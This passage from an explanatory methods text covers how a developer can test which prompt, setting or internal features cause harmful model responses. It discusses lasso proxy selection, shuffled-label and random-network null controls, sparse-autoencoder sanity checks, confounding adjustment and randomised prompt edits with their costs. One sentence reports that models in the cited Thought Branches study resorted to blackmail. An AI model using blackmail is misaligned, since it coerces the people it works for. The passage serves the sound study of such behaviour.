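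If both features are standardised, the covariance with the harm score is 0.18 for the rating and 0.24 for the number of messages. As λ falls, the number of messages enters the lasso at 0.24 and the rating at about 0.125. For any λ between those values, the lasso keeps the number of messages, which is a proxy, and drops the rating, which measures the cause. Even with no penalty and unlimited data, the coefficients would be 0.20 for the number of messages and 0.08 for the rating. If determination were measured perfectly, the proxy's unpenalised coefficient would be zero. Accurately logged settings therefore have an advantage in selection over properties that somebody has to judge from the text, whichever of them causes harm.

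### Shuffled outcomes and added noise

The developer can expose some simpler faults by shuffling the harm labels so that no feature can predict them. The developer then reruns the whole analysis, including any screening and the choice of λ, and counts the features it selects.

How the developer should shuffle labels depends on whether a feature varies within prompt families. If it does, the developer can shuffle labels within each family, which preserves the differences between families. This can't test a property of the template, because every family keeps its rate of harm. To check template properties, the developer has to exchange whole blocks of labels between families.

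In the constructed example, a 5% test that ignores the families selects about 37% of the irrelevant features that are constant within families. This is the fault that matters most, and exchanging whole blocks would reveal it. Shuffling all 4,000 labels freely would hide it, because the shuffle also removes the correlation within families, so the test would select only about 5% of these features.

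Shuffling also removes the real effects, so it can't expose false discoveries that depend on them, such as the irrelevant feature that the lasso had to include because it was correlated with two relevant ones. Adding noise features, as D'Alessandro and Thoresen did with the cholesterol data, leaves the real effects in place. The noise features should resemble the real ones. One way to make them is to copy the whole feature table and swap blocks of rows between families in the copy, which preserves how the copied features vary and correlate with one another. If the analysis selects six of the 500 copies, it is probably selecting at least six irrelevant real features, some of which are more likely to be selected than the copies because they are correlated with relevant features.

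Neither check would reveal the problem with "for research purposes", because shuffling breaks the link between repeat requests and harm, and the noise features are not linked to repeat requests.

### Randomly initialised networks

When the candidates come from inside a model, the developer can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this kind of check should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

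The paper's position is that explanations of a network are statistical estimates, so researchers should report their uncertainty and test them against an explicit alternative. With random networks as the alternative, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

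One experiment used simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the activations at each layer of the language model BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. In a third experiment, the final layers of Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places clearly better than copies that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere.

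A random network can do well because it preserves a lot of information about the words in its input, and words alone often reveal sentiment or a dangerous request. A feature that fails this test could still be useful for monitoring, but its success wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about harm.

Autoencoder features raise the same concern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to trained and random versions of the Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, automated scores for how well a written description fits a feature were similar for both versions, although the gap was clearer in the smallest models. Features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

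Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored about the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 vs. 0.72) and targeted edits to the model (0.73 vs. 0.72). A developer could run the selection step on such an autoencoder. If its features predict harm as well as those of a fully trained one, the description of any particular selected feature deserves little weight.

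### Features that pass the null controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests what happens to features that do pass. Its autoencoder experiment used two layers in each of two Pythia models. The researchers matched each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active, and accepted the match if the token was more than four times as common as usual. They also built four kinds of empty feature, such as a random direction, for each of the four layers, and the rule rejected all 16. With so few controls, a rule that accepted 17% of empty features would still have a 5% chance of rejecting all 16, even if the controls were a random sample of such features.

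The researchers then deleted the contribution of each layer's 150 most strongly matched features to the model's activations, one feature at a time, on new text. They counted a match as supported if the deletion harmed predictions of the matched token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could compare with controls, 45% passed, against 0.5% of the controls, which were about equally active but matched to other tokens. The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the 405 features did not show the specific effect it predicted.

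Some of those failures may be due to the test itself. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the directions that the researchers had constructed to have an effect, while 40% of the matched features passed. In the larger model, the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers couldn't use them to validate the test. A second test, which activated features where they were normally silent, supported 65% of the matches, and 30% failed both tests. Harm is less closely tied to a single token, so features selected to predict it could easily do worse.

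Guo and colleagues explain why association and intervention can give different results. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers that are equal on every natural prompt, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first number has a slope of one, but changing the first number alone has no effect. No statistic calculated from the activations and outputs on those prompts could show which number affects the output.

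The model's gradients can separate them, because they measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. Guo and colleagues estimate an intervention's effect by multiplying the change in each activation by the output's sensitivity to it, then summing the products and averaging over prompts. This takes one backward pass per prompt. When they deleted single features in four models, the gradients predicted the direction of nonzero changes 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for regressions. The regressions did worse than chance partly because they often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The regressions used only last-token activations, and many features were active only at earlier tokens.

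Using gradients to choose which internal features to test therefore takes little compute, but gradients predict effects accurately only for small enough changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their maximum natural activation, most predictions were wrong by more than half of the predicted effect. Deleting a feature can also mislead, because if either of two internal signals is enough to produce a harmful response, deleting only one changes nothing.

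### Adjusting for confounding in text

Sometimes the confounder can be inferred from the text of a prompt. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, use autoencoder features to adjust for it. Their lasso predicts the treatment instead of the outcome, so in the web-search example it would select text features that predict whether search is on. They add features until a test detects no further information about the treatment in the remaining ones. They then either match treated and untreated texts with similar features or use double machine learning, which uses the features to predict the treatment and the outcome separately, then relates the errors of one prediction to the errors of the other.

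They tested this on real newsgroup posts with simulated treatments and outcomes. The true effect was 2, and the post's topic was the confounder. The table shows results for three topics, including the coverage of 95% confidence intervals.

| Adjustment | Average bias | Coverage | Treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0% | all |
| Matching on all 128 features | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% |
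| Matching on selected features | 0.027 | 77% | 4.8% |
| Double machine learning, selected features | 0.058 | 0% | all |

Matching removed most of the bias but discarded more than 95% of the treated texts. Double machine learning kept them, but its intervals were far too narrow. In the ten simulations that Zhong and colleagues show in detail, the number of selected features ranged from 22 to 109, probably because many features encoded the same topic. On European Union laws with several overlapping topics, matching again removed most of the bias but kept less than 1% of the treated texts, while double machine learning left almost half of the bias.

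*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adjusts for a language model's internal representation of the text instead. Any such method works only if the text contains the confounder. In the earlier example, adjustment could reduce the bias if people word repeat requests differently, but not if they paste the same request again.

### Randomising the selected features

An experiment can remove confounding without measuring the confounder. The developer selects features on one sample, fixes the list, and collects new prompts. For each prompt, a random draw decides whether a selected feature is present. Repeat requests would then be equally common among prompts with and without "for research purposes", and both groups would have a harm rate of 1.8%.

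If ten features are selected, the developer has to correct for only ten tests, and the new estimates are not exaggerated if the developer reports all of them. The analysis still has to account for prompt families, including the possibility that a feature's effect differs between them.

Settings are the easiest features to randomise. The developer can run the same logged prompts with web search on and off, so that search is no longer correlated with the user's determination. Testing a training-data feature requires retraining on altered data, while testing a property of the text requires editing it. Language models can now write and test these edits with little supervision.

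In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to explain it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers also tested whether three tools for reading a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, helped another AI model predict which edits would change behaviour. None of them improved on reading the transcript alone, so these tools don't yet seem able to replace testing the edits.

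### When an edit changes more than one property

Randomising an edit shows that the edit has an effect, but the edit may change more than the selected feature. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, its answer changed on 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing. When they compared that study's edits with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens, only five of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. The same approach did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it doesn't hide every effect.

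Comparing rates of harm gives a developer some protection against this problem. If paraphrasing makes as many harmless responses harmful as it makes harmful responses harmless, it adds noise but doesn't change the average rate. An edit with a consistent side effect, such as always making the prompt longer, would still bias the comparison. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases, matched for the amount of text changed, are therefore useful as a third condition.

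Rewriting twice can cancel some side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *RATE* for reward models, which score the quality of responses. Suppose a language model removes the selected feature from a prompt and also fixes the typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then measure the effect of both changes together. If the language model puts the feature back, the developer can compare two versions that are both free of typos. Reber and colleagues proved that this gives the right average effect if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the feature's effect. The second condition may not hold for rates of harm, where one change often multiplies the effect of another.

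Researchers can also adjust for the side effects statistically. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* points out that a full embedding of the edited text usually reveals whether the feature is present, so texts with the feature have no comparable texts without it. The paper proposes removing from the embedding whatever the feature predicts, then adjusting for the rest. The remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other properties still differ between the two groups and L measures how strongly they can affect the outcome. The method did well in simulations, but the researchers generated the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, which favours the method.

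Small edits can also miss part of an effect. Adding "I'm a doctor" to a prompt, for example, doesn't give it a doctor's vocabulary. *LIBERTy* (2026) reports that edits by language models resemble those by people, but do badly when compared with the correct changes, which researchers can calculate when they know how the text was generated. In *Thought Branches* (2025), handwritten changes to models' reasoning had almost no effect on whether they resorted to blackmail, while replacements the models generated in context sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The models often ignored or quickly overwrote insertions that didn't fit.

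Whether these problems matter depends on how the result will be used. A developer who plans to filter out the phrase "for research purposes" needs to know the effect of deleting those exact words, including any side effects. A researcher who wants to claim that the phrase's meaning causes harm needs to test several different wordings and include a random effect for wording in the model.

### The cost of testing ten features or all 500

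Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1–2 on model usage per investigation, with 5 to 15 edits per investigation and 30 responses per prompt. At that price, 500 investigations would cost at most $1,000. But they counted an edit as changing behaviour only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points. If a feature raised the rate of harm from 2% to 4%, 30 responses would contain an average of only 0.6 more harmful ones.

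The next table shows how many responses the developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting each such doubling. It assumes a separate experiment for each feature, one response per prompt, and a 5% family-wise error rate.

| Features tested | Responses per feature | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| 30 | 4,600 | 138,000 |
| 500 | 6,500 | 3.2 million |

If generating and labelling a response cost one cent, testing ten features would cost about $390 and testing all 500 about $32,000. Writing and checking 500 edits would add to the difference. Confirming weaker effects would take far more responses, about 620,000 for ten features at a coefficient of 0.20.

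Selection makes the experiment smaller, but the experiment can't confirm a cause that the selection missed. In the constructed example, the Bonferroni correction found an average of 0.3 of the ten relevant features, while an uncorrected 5% test selected about 30 features, including about five of the relevant ones. If an experiment will follow, the longer list seems better. The experiment needs some extra responses to test the false discoveries, but it should eliminate most of them.

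When the developer can switch settings independently, one experiment can test many of them together, as with the randomly included data sources in the previous section. Testing 500 settings this way would take about 6,500 responses in total, compared with 3,900 for ten, so there would be little reason to select first. This wouldn't work for 500 properties of the text, because nobody could add and remove them all independently and keep the prompt readable.
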